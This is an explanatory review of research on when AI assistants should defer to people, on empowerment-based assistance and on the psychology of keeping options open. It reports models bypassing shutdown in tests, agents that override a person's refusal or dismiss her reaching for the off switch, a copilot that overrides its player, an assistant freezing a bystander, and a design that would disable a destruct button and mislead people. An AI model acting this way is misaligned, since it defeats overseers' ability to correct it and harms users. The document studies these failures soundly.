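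A robot can do better than an obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys the person it acts for, which is dangerous if it misunderstands what she cares about. For example, a robot that considers only price and location may treat her refusal of a cheap, central hotel as a mistake, when she refused because the hotel has no lift. Milli and colleagues suggested that robots might judge when to obey but should err on the side of obedience.

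Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make deferring the worse choice. The robot may mishear Alice, or she may lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If the robot is 90 per cent sure she will like the hotel, and the chance of such an error is e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e. That is worse than booking when e is above about 1.2 per cent.

The robot could instead listen to her answer and then decide for itself. If e is 2 per cent and she says no, it should put the chance that she dislikes the hotel at 84 per cent. But it believes the hotel would be worth 45 on average if she likes it and −5 if she does not. Booking therefore still has an expected value of about 2.8, so the robot would book whatever she said. An agent can value information from a person without letting her decide.

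This may be reasonable if the robot's belief is sound. Neth objects that designers have to get that belief right, even though the off-switch game was meant to spare them from specifying people's preferences exactly. The stakes may also be far higher than a hotel bill. One example, borrowed from Russell, is a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A robot confident enough that people would accept this might go ahead without asking.

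A partial answer is to make the agent defer more often than its own calculation recommends. Designers have good reason to do this when they do not fully trust the agent's belief, at least if its questions are not much of a burden. With the same figures and an error rate of 2 per cent, always deferring would be worth 39.7 by the robot's own estimate, only 0.3 less than booking. If its belief is too optimistic and the true values range from −40 to 60, deferring is worth about 17.5 and booking only 10.

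Benavoli and colleagues reply to the objection about misleading answers by including human mistakes in their model from the start. But Neth's robot also takes mistakes into account, and that is why it books. Benavoli and colleagues also find that whether an uncertain agent should defer to someone who makes mistakes depends on the numbers. They prove that a person has no reason to lie to an agent that serves only her. This proof doesn't cover mishearing or self-deception, and they accept that people may have reasons to lie to an agent that serves several of them.

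A person may also reject a good action because she does not know what the agent knows. Garber and colleagues showed, as Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge, that the guarantee can fail when the human and the machine have different beliefs about the world. If the agent knows that a strike has closed the cheaper hotel, it should tell Alice before asking her to approve the expensive one.

### Agents that would rather not know

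The off-switch result resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that free information can't make a decision worse on average if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly when it learns something. Neth argues that AI agents may meet neither condition.

Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious agent starts from the worst possible result and discounts its chances of doing better, for example by squaring their probabilities. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and a person who judges correctly 80 per cent of the time can approve or reject it. If the agent follows her decision, it has a 0.4 chance of gaining 10, a 0.5 chance of 0 and a 0.1 chance of losing 10. The expected utility is 3, so an ordinary agent would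 ask. The cautious agent values the same plan at

−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3

The cautious agent would rather do nothing, which is worth 0, than ask the person and risk being misled into acting. Failing to defer is harmless here because the agent doesn't act either. But it shows that the guarantee of deference depends on how the agent treats risk, and many people would want an agent to be cautious on their behalf.

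Neth also doubts that a real agent could be certain of updating correctly. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computing, and a sufficiently advanced agent would know that its own mechanisms could fail. If it assigns any probability to updating badly, it should refuse free information in some situations.

In response, Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an agent learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect choices. An agent that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Even a rough approximation led to decisions close to those of the most accurate method. The computing problem therefore looks manageable in small cases, though they accept that it is an open question how an agent should keep updating in a changing world.

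These arguments are about agents that follow a known decision rule. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. A proof about the off-switch game therefore can't establish that a language-model agent will defer.

### When the agent has learned enough

Even an agent that values learning may stop deferring once it has little left to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, called this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose a robot proposes many actions, each worth +10 or −10 to a person who misjudges one in ten. At first it is 60 per cent sure that each one is good, so deferring to her is worth 5 on average and acting without her is worth 2. After watching her for a year it is 95 per cent sure, so deferring is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9.

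If the robot has learned what she wants, it should act this way, since few people would want an assistant that asked the same question on every trip. But a robot that has wrongly become 95 per cent sure makes the same calculation. She is most likely to reach for the off switch when she thinks it has misunderstood her, and it may dismiss her attempt as one of her occasional mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, an agent with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to someone who sometimes makes mistakes.

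One reply is that the robot usually has more to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person's tastes, θ, as fixed, but people change their minds. Suppose the robot allows a one in five chance that her tastes have changed. It is 95 per cent sure what she wants if her tastes are the same, but only 60 per cent sure again if they have changed, so overall it is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 per cent sure. Deferring is then worth 7.8 and acting 7.6, so the robot should go back to asking her.

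People may also still be finding out what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) models a person who chooses repeatedly among options and learns from the results, like a newcomer trying a city's cafés. In simulations, an assistant that accounted for her learning usually helped, but one that assumed she already knew her preferences, apart from occasional slips, could leave her worse off than having no assistant. The second assistant may mistake her early experiments for settled tastes. An agent that makes this mistake with Ana could become confident about something she has not yet decided.

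This reply works only if designers build the possibility of change into the agent's model and the agent does not become too sure about that as well. Another approach is to have agents ask for help when a mistake could be irreparable. In *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell prove that in their setting, any method that avoids irreparable errors by asking for help also earns a high reward, with an average shortfall per step that shrinks towards zero over time. But the agent needs a helper who gives sound guidance, so the proof does not solve the problem of mistaken answers.

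### Preferences that a person cannot rank

Benavoli and colleagues argue that some choices that look like mistakes aren't mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between a hotel next to her meeting for $300 and one an hour away for $180. She cares about both money and rest, and neither hotel is better for both. If an agent makes her choose, she may pick the near one on Monday and the cheap one on Tuesday because she weighs money and rest differently each day.

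An agent that assumes she has a single scale of preferences sees a contradiction and concludes she is unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if this agent is also certain about her preferences, it will never defer to her, even though she has made no mistake. The data used to train language models often has the same flaw, because people must choose the better of two answers and can't say that they are unable to rank them.

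They propose letting people give that reply and having the agent learn a separate utility for each concern. Under one version of the rule, the agent treats an option as better only if it is at least as good on every concern and better on at least one. By this standard, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or doing nothing, whether or not the agent is uncertain. If the agent can't rank the options, it does not act on its own.

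This is a promising answer to the problem of fully updated deference. An agent could know exactly how much someone values money and rest and still have no grounds for choosing between the hotels for her. Its reason to defer would come from her preferences themselves, so that reason would not disappear as the agent learned more.

But this protection is incomplete. If the person makes real mistakes as well, an agent with no uncertainty again has reason not to defer. The rule also guarantees only that deferring is never worse, so developers have to add another rule that makes the agent defer when no option is clearly better. Most purchases involve a trade-off between price and quality, so an agent that stopped at every such conflict would ask far too often.

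### A separate rule for shutting down

Designers could also avoid relying on uncertainty for the most important instructions. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

Rewarding an agent for obeying a shutdown instruction may not be enough to make it obey. If obeying is worth 100 and the agent has eleven tasks left, each worth 10, it gains more by ignoring the instruction. Raising the reward only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a strict order of priority. Under their proposal, the agent first compares actions by whether they comply with the instruction and considers its tasks only when choosing among actions that comply, so no amount of other work can outweigh the instruction.

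Strict priority suits "shut down" because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as they do by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. It suits vaguer rules less well. A robot that gave absolute priority to never killing anyone might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk. Benavoli and colleagues leave building a system with strict priority to future work. Giving "shut down" priority only makes an agent comply once someone has given the instruction, so it does not make the agent ask before booking the wrong hotel.

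People can also limit which decisions they hand over. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues prove that it makes sense for someone to let an agent take every possible decision only if its values are almost exactly the same as hers and she trusts its beliefs. For a particular kind of decision, delegating can be worthwhile even when the agent's values differ noticeably, as when people use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay. Someone might therefore let an agent choose her flights but still decide for herself whether to cancel a trip, however confident the agent becomes.

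## Can an agent keep options open without knowing the person's goals?

An agent in an assistance game serves a person well only if its belief about her goal is sound. If her real goal is missing from the possibilities it considers, it can become very confident about the wrong one. Some researchers have therefore built assistants that try to increase how much a person can do, instead of guessing what she wants.

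Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, just as they would rather be free than imprisoned. They can see which situation prepares them for more without working out what they will do in it. Empowerment is an attempt to measure how much a situation prepares someone to do.

### Counting what a person can bring about

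A person's empowerment is the most information that her actions can carry about what happens later. If A is the series of actions she takes from her present situation, and S is the situation that results, then

Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for choosing questions. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the result before seeing what she does, and H(S given A) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is large when the result depends on what she does. "Max" means the formula uses whichever mix of actions makes the difference largest, so it measures what she could do, even if she usually does something else.

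If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations she can reach. Suppose she stands on a grid and can step in four directions or stay where she is:

| Where she stands | Squares within one move | Empowerment | Squares within two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.3 bits | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| A corner | 3 | 1.6 bits | 6 | 2.6 bits |
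| Blocked on every side | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

Extra options add to a person's empowerment only if they lead to different results. A passenger in a broken lift that stops at random floors has no empowerment, however many buttons there are. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. One door is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so opening all four would empower her no more than opening the right two.

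### Moving obstacles without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues built an assistant that earns reward for increasing a person's empowerment. They tested it on a grid where a simulated person was trying to reach a square, and the assistant could move the heavy blocks in her way. It saw where she and the blocks were, but not where she was going. To estimate her empowerment, it simulated 1,000 sequences of moves and took the logarithm of the number of different outcomes.

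The researchers compared it with an assistant that guessed. This one gave a probability to each square that might be her goal, and updated the probabilities each time she acted. In one version of the test, the person started in the centre with a block on each of her four sides. These are the results over 100 trials:

| Assistant | She reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all the squares | 50% | 2.27 |
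| Guesses between two squares, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two squares, not including the right one | 55% | 3.3 |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The guessing assistant failed when it moved a block onto her goal. She stopped beside the block and waited, so the assistant got no more evidence about where she wanted to go, and neither of them did anything useful until the trial ended after 1,000 steps. An assistant trying to increase her empowerment would have moved the block, because it limited her movements wherever she was going.

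Guessing from a short list saved about 2.2 steps when the list was correct. How reliable the list must be for guessing to be the better method depends on how many steps a failure wastes. If a failure wastes all 1,000 steps, increasing her empowerment takes fewer steps on average once the chance that her goal is missing from the list of two exceeds about 0.5 per cent. If she could shout "not there!" and a failure wasted only 20 steps, guessing would be better until that chance reached about 27 per cent. The risk of guessing therefore depends as much on whether she can correct the assistant as on the guessing itself, and people can usually speak.

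The advantage was smaller when the person started in a corner behind two blocks. In that case, guessing among all the squares succeeded in 90 per cent of trials.

The 2020 method was also hard to extend to more complicated grids. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with five, seven and ten blocks, and the method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Their own assistant did better. It learned from experience which futures tended to follow which of the person's actions, and tried to increase the influence of the actions she actually took. Researchers call this influence effective empowerment. They call the original measure, which is about what she could do, potential empowerment. A hiker on a mountain top who could walk down any of several paths has a lot of potential empowerment, and uses it when she picks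 a path.

The people in these grids were simulated, but Du and colleagues also recruited 20 real people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. An AI copilot that could not see the site adjusted their steering. With an ordinary copilot, players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time. When the copilot was also rewarded for a rough substitute for empowerment, based on how widely the craft's possible future positions varied, they succeeded 33 per cent of the time. This copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer anywhere. Players said it made parts of the task easier, but they did not report significantly more control once the analysis corrected for the number of survey questions.

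The result depended on how much weight the copilot gave to empowerment. When the researchers set this weight too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering scores high on empowerment because the craft can still land anywhere, but the player loses the game.

### Writing code up to the next decision

To avoid this failure, an assistant needs a way to tell which work it can do for a person and which decisions it should leave to her. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, propose one for coding assistants, which suggest how a program might continue while the programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block of code that is mostly right. The programmer accepts it, then has to find and fix the one part that rests on a wrong assumption.

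Their training method, Empower, needs only a collection of programs. It works like this:

1. It takes a program and picks a random point in it.
2. A language model estimates how likely the code that actually comes next was, given everything before it.
3. The method keeps the longest stretch of that code whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. The assistant learns to write that stretch and then stop.

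Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of about 0.90, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.54. The assistant therefore learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Predictable typing carries little information, so it adds little to the programmer's empowerment. If anyone could tell what she was about to write, writing it herself hardly affects what the program becomes, and she gives up little influence by letting the assistant do it. Her next choice then comes at a point where the program could go several ways. The assistant doesn't need to know which way she wants, and it never interrupts her with a question.

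Eighteen people tried the method on Python problems. Each first worked without help, then spent 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was a small Llama model with Empower training. The other was the same model without that training and with a limit on the length of its suggestions.

| | Empower | Untrained model with a length limit |
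|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people kept more of the text they accepted. But they still rejected more than nine in ten suggestions, and the difference in how relevant the suggestions seemed, though in Empower's favour, was not statistically significant. Empower's suggestions were also about half as long, so people may have liked it mainly because it bothered them less. The study did not include an equally brief assistant without the training.

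Simulations suggest that brevity is only part of the explanation. Another language model simulated the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion before adding some code. The researchers tried several alternatives, including an untrained assistant with a much tighter length limit and assistants trained to write fixed-length stretches of code.

| Programmer | Assistant | Problems solved with Empower | With the best alternative |
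|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, although its lead in the fifth is small enough that it could be due to chance. The paper's summary reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over ordinary training, but in the detailed results the improvement ranges from about 31 to 191 per cent. The model that played the programmer also generated the training programs, so the assistant had learned to predict that particular partner, and a real programmer may be harder to predict.

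A more basic difficulty is that a predictable step can still be important. In a script that clears out old files, the line that deletes them may be both the easiest to predict and the one the programmer most wants to check. Her variable names are hard to predict but rarely matter. In an editor, she can read each suggestion before accepting it. But Ellis and colleagues suggest that future agents could take an action automatically whenever they can predict that the person would take it. An agent that was 95 per cent sure she would delete the files would then delete them before she had seen the line.

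### Penalties for closing off possibilities

Other researchers give the agent an ordinary task and penalise it for closing off possibilities. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020, the designers add a set of extra goals, which can be unrelated to the task. The agent loses reward when an action changes how well it could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing. If a robot smashes a vase while crossing a room, it can no longer pursue any goal that requires the vase, so the penalty gives it a reason to go round.

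Victoria Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks method, also from 2020, rewards the agent for remaining able to do tasks that someone might give it later. This reward alone could encourage the agent to stop people from using things up, for example by hiding a cake that someone might later ask it to serve. The method therefore ignores any task that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing.

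Both methods measure what the agent itself could still do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this point about attainable utility preservation and contrasts it with measuring what people can do. The difference matters when an agent can do things its user can't. Suppose an agent moves its user's files to a server that only the agent can open. The agent can still do everything it could do before, so it may incur no penalty, but the user has lost access to her own work.

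Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe a related gap, in which a result can remain possible only because someone else can bring it about. If an assistant takes over a couple's joint calendar, every evening may still be available for dinner, even though nothing either of them types into the calendar has any effect. Measures of which situations remain reachable would miss this loss, but empowerment would fall because it depends on the effects of the person's own actions.

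Penalties do have a practical advantage, because an agent can estimate its own abilities without a model of the person it acts for. To calculate her empowerment, it has to know what actions she can take and what they would lead to, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that her actions may be hard to observe.

### Which options matter

Salge and colleagues recognised that an agent that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal that leaves few options, even if someone wants it. Empowerment also counts all differences between outcomes equally. A changeable ticket gives Ana a choice of two days, which is 1 bit. A fixed Friday ticket gives her a choice of 128 seats, which is 7 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would buy the fixed ticket, even though the wrong day would cost her 80 and the wrong seat only 2.

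Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that when there are finitely many possible situations, a person or machine with high empowerment is guaranteed some ability to adapt to a goal that appears later. But the proof assumes that the goal is no more likely to favour one situation than another. If some situations matter more than others, empowerment can be arbitrarily high while the ability to reach what matters is close to zero. A 2024 proof by Myers and colleagues, which links empowerment to getting what one wants, also assumes evenly spread goals.

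Even when goals are evenly spread, more empowerment can mean less ability to adapt. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, an agent can start where it can reliably reach either of two destinations, or where it can aim for any of three but sometimes ends up at the wrong one. The first starting place has higher empowerment because the agent's actions determine the result more precisely, but the second is better on average for an agent that doesn't yet know where it will need to go. When positions are continuous, an agent may even have endless distinguishable options that are all worth practically the same.

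People also choose to have fewer options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to far fewer places on holiday. They do not want an assistant to stand in the way of that decision, but one that only maximised empowerment could have a reason to. The same applies to someone who signs a long lease or promises to look after a neighbour's dog. To help with such plans, the assistant has to know that the person wants them, and this approach was meant to work without that knowledge.

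An assistant can also leave all of someone's options in place and still take a decision away from her. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, centres its definition of empowerment on acting on one's own values. A user might discuss environmental policy with an assistant and unconsciously feel pressure to put economic needs first. She could still vote or campaign as she liked, so she would have as many options as before, but her choices would reflect her own judgement less.

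### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that keeps one person's options open can reduce other people's. Yang and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which gives the manager more flexibility and the rest of the team less.

The experiment used small grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant tried either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The experiment covered 100 generated layouts for each set of powers the assistant might have, and measured how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

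| What the assistant could do | Assistant that increased the user's empowerment | Assistant that inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant could harm the bystander without aiming to. In one layout it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. The 96 per cent figure came from an assistant that learned to freeze the bystander. The researchers suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The assistant that increased the user's empowerment already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it gained less by freezing anyone.

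Some of these losses are failures to help. In another layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there. This counted as disempowerment because the comparison was with an assistant that moved boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. The rates might have been lower if the comparison had been with an assistant that did nothing.

Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant working only for the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint aim increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Someone therefore has to decide how much a user should give up for a stranger, and a company that sells personal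 assistants has a reason to favour its customers.

### Combining several people's power

A simple sum lets a large gain for one person cancel out another's loss. Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that limits this. They start by measuring how many goals each person can attain:

Power = log₂ Σ (chance of attaining a goal)²

The sum covers every goal she might have, and goals that would take longer to attain count for less. Squaring the chance of attaining each goal favours reliable options. If she can certainly attain either of two goals, the sum is 2 and her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she has an even chance of attaining any of four goals, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and her power is log₂ 1 = 0.

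The agent then combines everyone's power at a given moment as follows:

Combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power)

This sum covers all the people affected. The designers choose ξ, a positive number that sets how strongly the agent protects whoever has least. If ξ is 1 and all the goals are certain, each person adds to the sum 1 divided by the number of goals she can attain, and the agent tries to make the total small.

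Suppose two people can each attain four goals. Heitzig and Potham's formula adds the reciprocals of these numbers, giving 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, and the agent should keep this total low. If the agent could give one person 16 goals by leaving the other with two, the total would rise to 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.5625, so it should not make the change. Adding up their bits (the base-2 logarithm of each person's number of goals) would favour the change, because the sum would rise from 4 to 5. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, no number of goals for the first person could make up for the second person's loss.

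They prove a stronger protection for a person's last choice. Suppose several people have two goals each, and the agent could leave one person with only one. No gain for the other people can justify this if there are at most 2^ξ − 1 of them. That limit is one other person when ξ is 1 and three when ξ is 2. The researchers accept that this may look extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. The formula could still lead to strange results, because it protects a person's last choice whether it concerns medical treatment or the colour of a mug.

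The proposal includes a model of how people make mistakes. Someone who faces a huge number of options may choose badly, so the agent would limit how many it offers. It would also ask for confirmation before some irreversible steps. In one example, a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and the agent does best by asking her to confirm once.

Other predictions are less welcome. The agent would usually allow people to pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham present no experiments, so we don't yet know which of these behaviours would appear in a real system.

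Their formula also gives equal weight to every goal a person might have, so it doesn't solve the problem of Ana's 128 seats. They suggest that an agent could instead weight the goals by how likely each person is to have them, and update those weights as it learns. The agent would then need a belief about what people want after all, but it could still protect some options it didn't expect them to use.

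## When does keeping options open serve the person badly?

Keeping an option open can burden a person in ways other than its price, the main drawback discussed so far. When Ana's assistant pays 15 for a changeable ticket, Ana also has to make the later choice and live with knowing that she could still change her mind. Some people also have to resist an option they would rather not have. If these burdens are large, an agent may help someone more by committing.

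### Choosing takes effort

Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for the idea that having more options can make people less willing to choose, or less satisfied with what they chose. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes the best-known evidence. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery shop with either 6 or 24 jams, and gave a discount coupon to everyone who stopped. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3 per cent of them bought a jam, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw six.

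Later researchers had trouble repeating this result. Scheibehenne found no such harm among 504 people in a German supermarket, and attempts with chocolates and jelly beans also failed.

Scheibehenne and his co-authors combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants in total. The small selections had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. Larger selections made people worse off by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), which is close to zero. But the results varied more between experiments than chance would explain.

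In *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (2015), Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and reached a different conclusion. Larger selections were more likely to cause overload when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they mainly wanted to save effort. After allowing for these factors, the researchers found that the size of the selection had a significant overall effect on overload.

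The two analyses are partly compatible, because an average near zero can hide harm to some people and benefits to others. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that people with clear preferences or expertise did better with more options. Several experiments in their analysis show how much the circumstances can matter. In this table, a positive number means that the larger selection made people worse off:

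| What people chose | Circumstances | Effect of a larger selection, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | They had a clear ideal in mind | −0.36 |
| Chocolates | They had no clear ideal | 0.72 |
| Pencils | One feature described | −0.12 |
| Pencils | Six features described | 0.81 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 |
| Chocolates | Time pressure | 1.21 |

These experiments were small, and the two results on time pressure came from only 21 people each. The analyses also differ on how predictable overload is. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no conditions that reliably produced it, while Chernev and colleagues reported a reliable effect for each of their four factors.

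An agent that sends a hurried traveller forty hotels, each with a dozen features, could easily overload her, though a ticket that covers two days is unlikely to overload anyone. The agent can avoid this without committing to one hotel by comparing them itself and sending her a short list. Sorting the options may also help. In one coffee experiment, a larger selection reduced satisfaction only when the researchers had not sorted the coffees into categories.

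### Being able to change one's mind

Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether people grow fonder of something when they can't exchange it. They taught 64 Harvard students to print photographs. Each student made two prints of pictures that mattered to them, kept one and gave the other to the researchers. Some had a few days to swap the prints, while others had to keep their first choice.

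Over the next few days, the students who could not swap grew fonder of the print they had kept than did those who could. Only one student asked to swap, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis. The difference remained about a week after the chance to swap had ended, although by then it was only marginally significant. Other students had predicted that the right to swap would not affect how they felt about their prints.

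A second experiment told students whether their choice was final only after they had chosen, which ruled out the possibility that those with a final choice had chosen more carefully. Sixty students ranked nine art posters, then picked either their third or fourth favourite to take home. Fifteen minutes later, those who could not exchange their poster ranked it 0.7 places higher on average. Those who had a month to exchange it ranked it almost the same as before. Students who predicted their reactions expected no difference, as in the first experiment.

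When 89 other students read about the two versions of this experiment, 66 per cent said they would rather take part in the one that allowed exchanges, although that version had left participants less fond of their posters.

Gilbert and Ebert argue that people look for the good in things they are stuck with. Someone who can't return a tiny sports car may come to enjoy how snug it feels, while a buyer who can still return it keeps wondering whether it is too small.

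The evidence is limited. Only 25 students in the photograph analysis lived with their choice, and the others made predictions. In the poster experiment, 12 of the 29 students who reported their actual feelings picked the poster they had just ranked lower, so the rankings were a rough measure of what they wanted.

The students also had little to learn after choosing, since they had already seen the photographs or posters they chose between. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to change a choice can be worthwhile when people know little about an option and could make a terrible mistake. They add that people may enjoy knowing that they can change their minds. Ana will learn something important when her negotiation ends, and liking her ticket slightly more would not make up for the 80 that flying on the wrong day would cost her.

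The finding is more relevant when someone has several good options and nothing more to learn about them. If an agent has booked one of two pleasant hotels, it should probably stop sending its user pictures of the other. It can mention in the confirmation that she can cancel, without asking her every few days whether she is still happy.

### Paying too much for options

People also seem to give up too much to keep options they have little use for. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game with three rooms. Each click inside a room paid a random amount that averaged 3 cents in every room. Moving to another room used up one of the player's 100 clicks and paid nothing. For some players, a door disappeared permanently if they ignored it for 15 clicks.

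Players whose doors could disappear changed rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 times for the others. They gave up 14 per cent of what they could have earned by staying in one room, while the others gave up 8 per cent.

Players did not know at first that the rooms paid the same on average, so some exploring made sense. In a second experiment, with 105 people, the researchers let some players practise first and told others that the averages were equal. Both groups changed rooms less than players who had neither advantage, but the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. A later experiment suggested that people cared more about not losing an option than about staying flexible.

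*Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) argues that the habit of keeping options open may be sensible in many real situations. An animal that eats the food in one place will soon need another, so it has good reason to keep alternatives available. But someone who divides her time among several musical instruments may never become good at any of them.

In their version of the game, 63 students visited three imaginary casinos, each with three slot machines in separate rooms. The students heard that a machine's payouts rose with play in one casino, fell in another and stayed the same in the third. The payouts actually followed the same pattern in all three.

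In the casino with supposedly steady payouts, students switched rooms 8.9 times when unused rooms could close and 5.5 times when rooms always stayed open. The risk of closure increased switching more where students expected payouts to shrink, which is when alternatives would be most useful. But it also increased switching where they expected payouts to grow, and the extra switching did not help them find better machines overall. People therefore seem to adjust to their circumstances but still switch too much to keep options open.

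People may give up an option more easily when they can see that it is worse. According to Neth and colleagues, *When to Walk Away* (Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, 2009) used nine options and found that people were more willing to abandon poor ones when the differences were clearer. Before paying to keep an expiring option, an agent could therefore explain to the person how it compares with the others.

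*A behavioral option value model of consumer product set choice* (Gorji, Donkers and Dellaert, 2024) measured how much weight people give to flexibility. The researchers asked 398 people to imagine choosing a health insurer, knowing they were equally likely to need 5 or 25 sessions of physical therapy. Each insurer offered three clinics, which differed in quality and distance from home. People cared more about quality and distance when they expected more sessions, so the best clinic could depend on how many they needed.

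The researchers first estimated how much each person valued quality and distance in each situation. They then used people's choices between insurers to estimate γ in this formula:

Value of a set of clinics = value of the best clinic to choose now + γ × option value

Here the option value is what a person gains by choosing the clinic after learning how many sessions she needs. Under the standard theory γ is 1, but the estimate was 3.9. In a second experiment, where 399 people imagined needing either 1 session or 99, the estimate was 6.0. The choices were hypothetical, and the estimates assume that the formula captures everything people liked about a set of clinics.

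An agent that copies its principal's wish for flexibility could therefore waste her money. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that Ana needs to fly on Friday. The right to change her ticket is worth 0.1 × 80 = 8, less than the fee of 15. But if Ana gave this benefit 3.9 times its standard weight, she would value it at about 31 and want to buy it. If the assistant bought it for her, she would lose an average of 7 on each such trip.

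The assistant should tell her the fee and how unlikely she is to need to change her ticket. If she still wants the changeable one, the assistant should buy it, because she may value the peace of mind and the decision is hers. But if she has only said that she "likes to be flexible", it should not assume she would pay any price for flexibility.

### Options a person would rather not have

Kreps assumed that adding options to a menu never makes it worse. That may be wrong for someone who expects to be tempted. For example, a dieter may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers, because she fears she would order one or find it unpleasant to resist.

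Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed a model in 2001 that covers both reasons. Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, explains it with an example. Each item has a long-run utility u, which is how good it is for her when nothing else tempts her, and a temptation utility v, which measures its pull at the table:

| Item | Long-run utility u | Temptation v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 | 4 |
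| Fish | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Burger | 1 | 4 | 5 |

She orders whichever item has the highest u + v, and the value of a menu A is

U(A) = (highest u + v of any item in A) − (highest v of any item in A)

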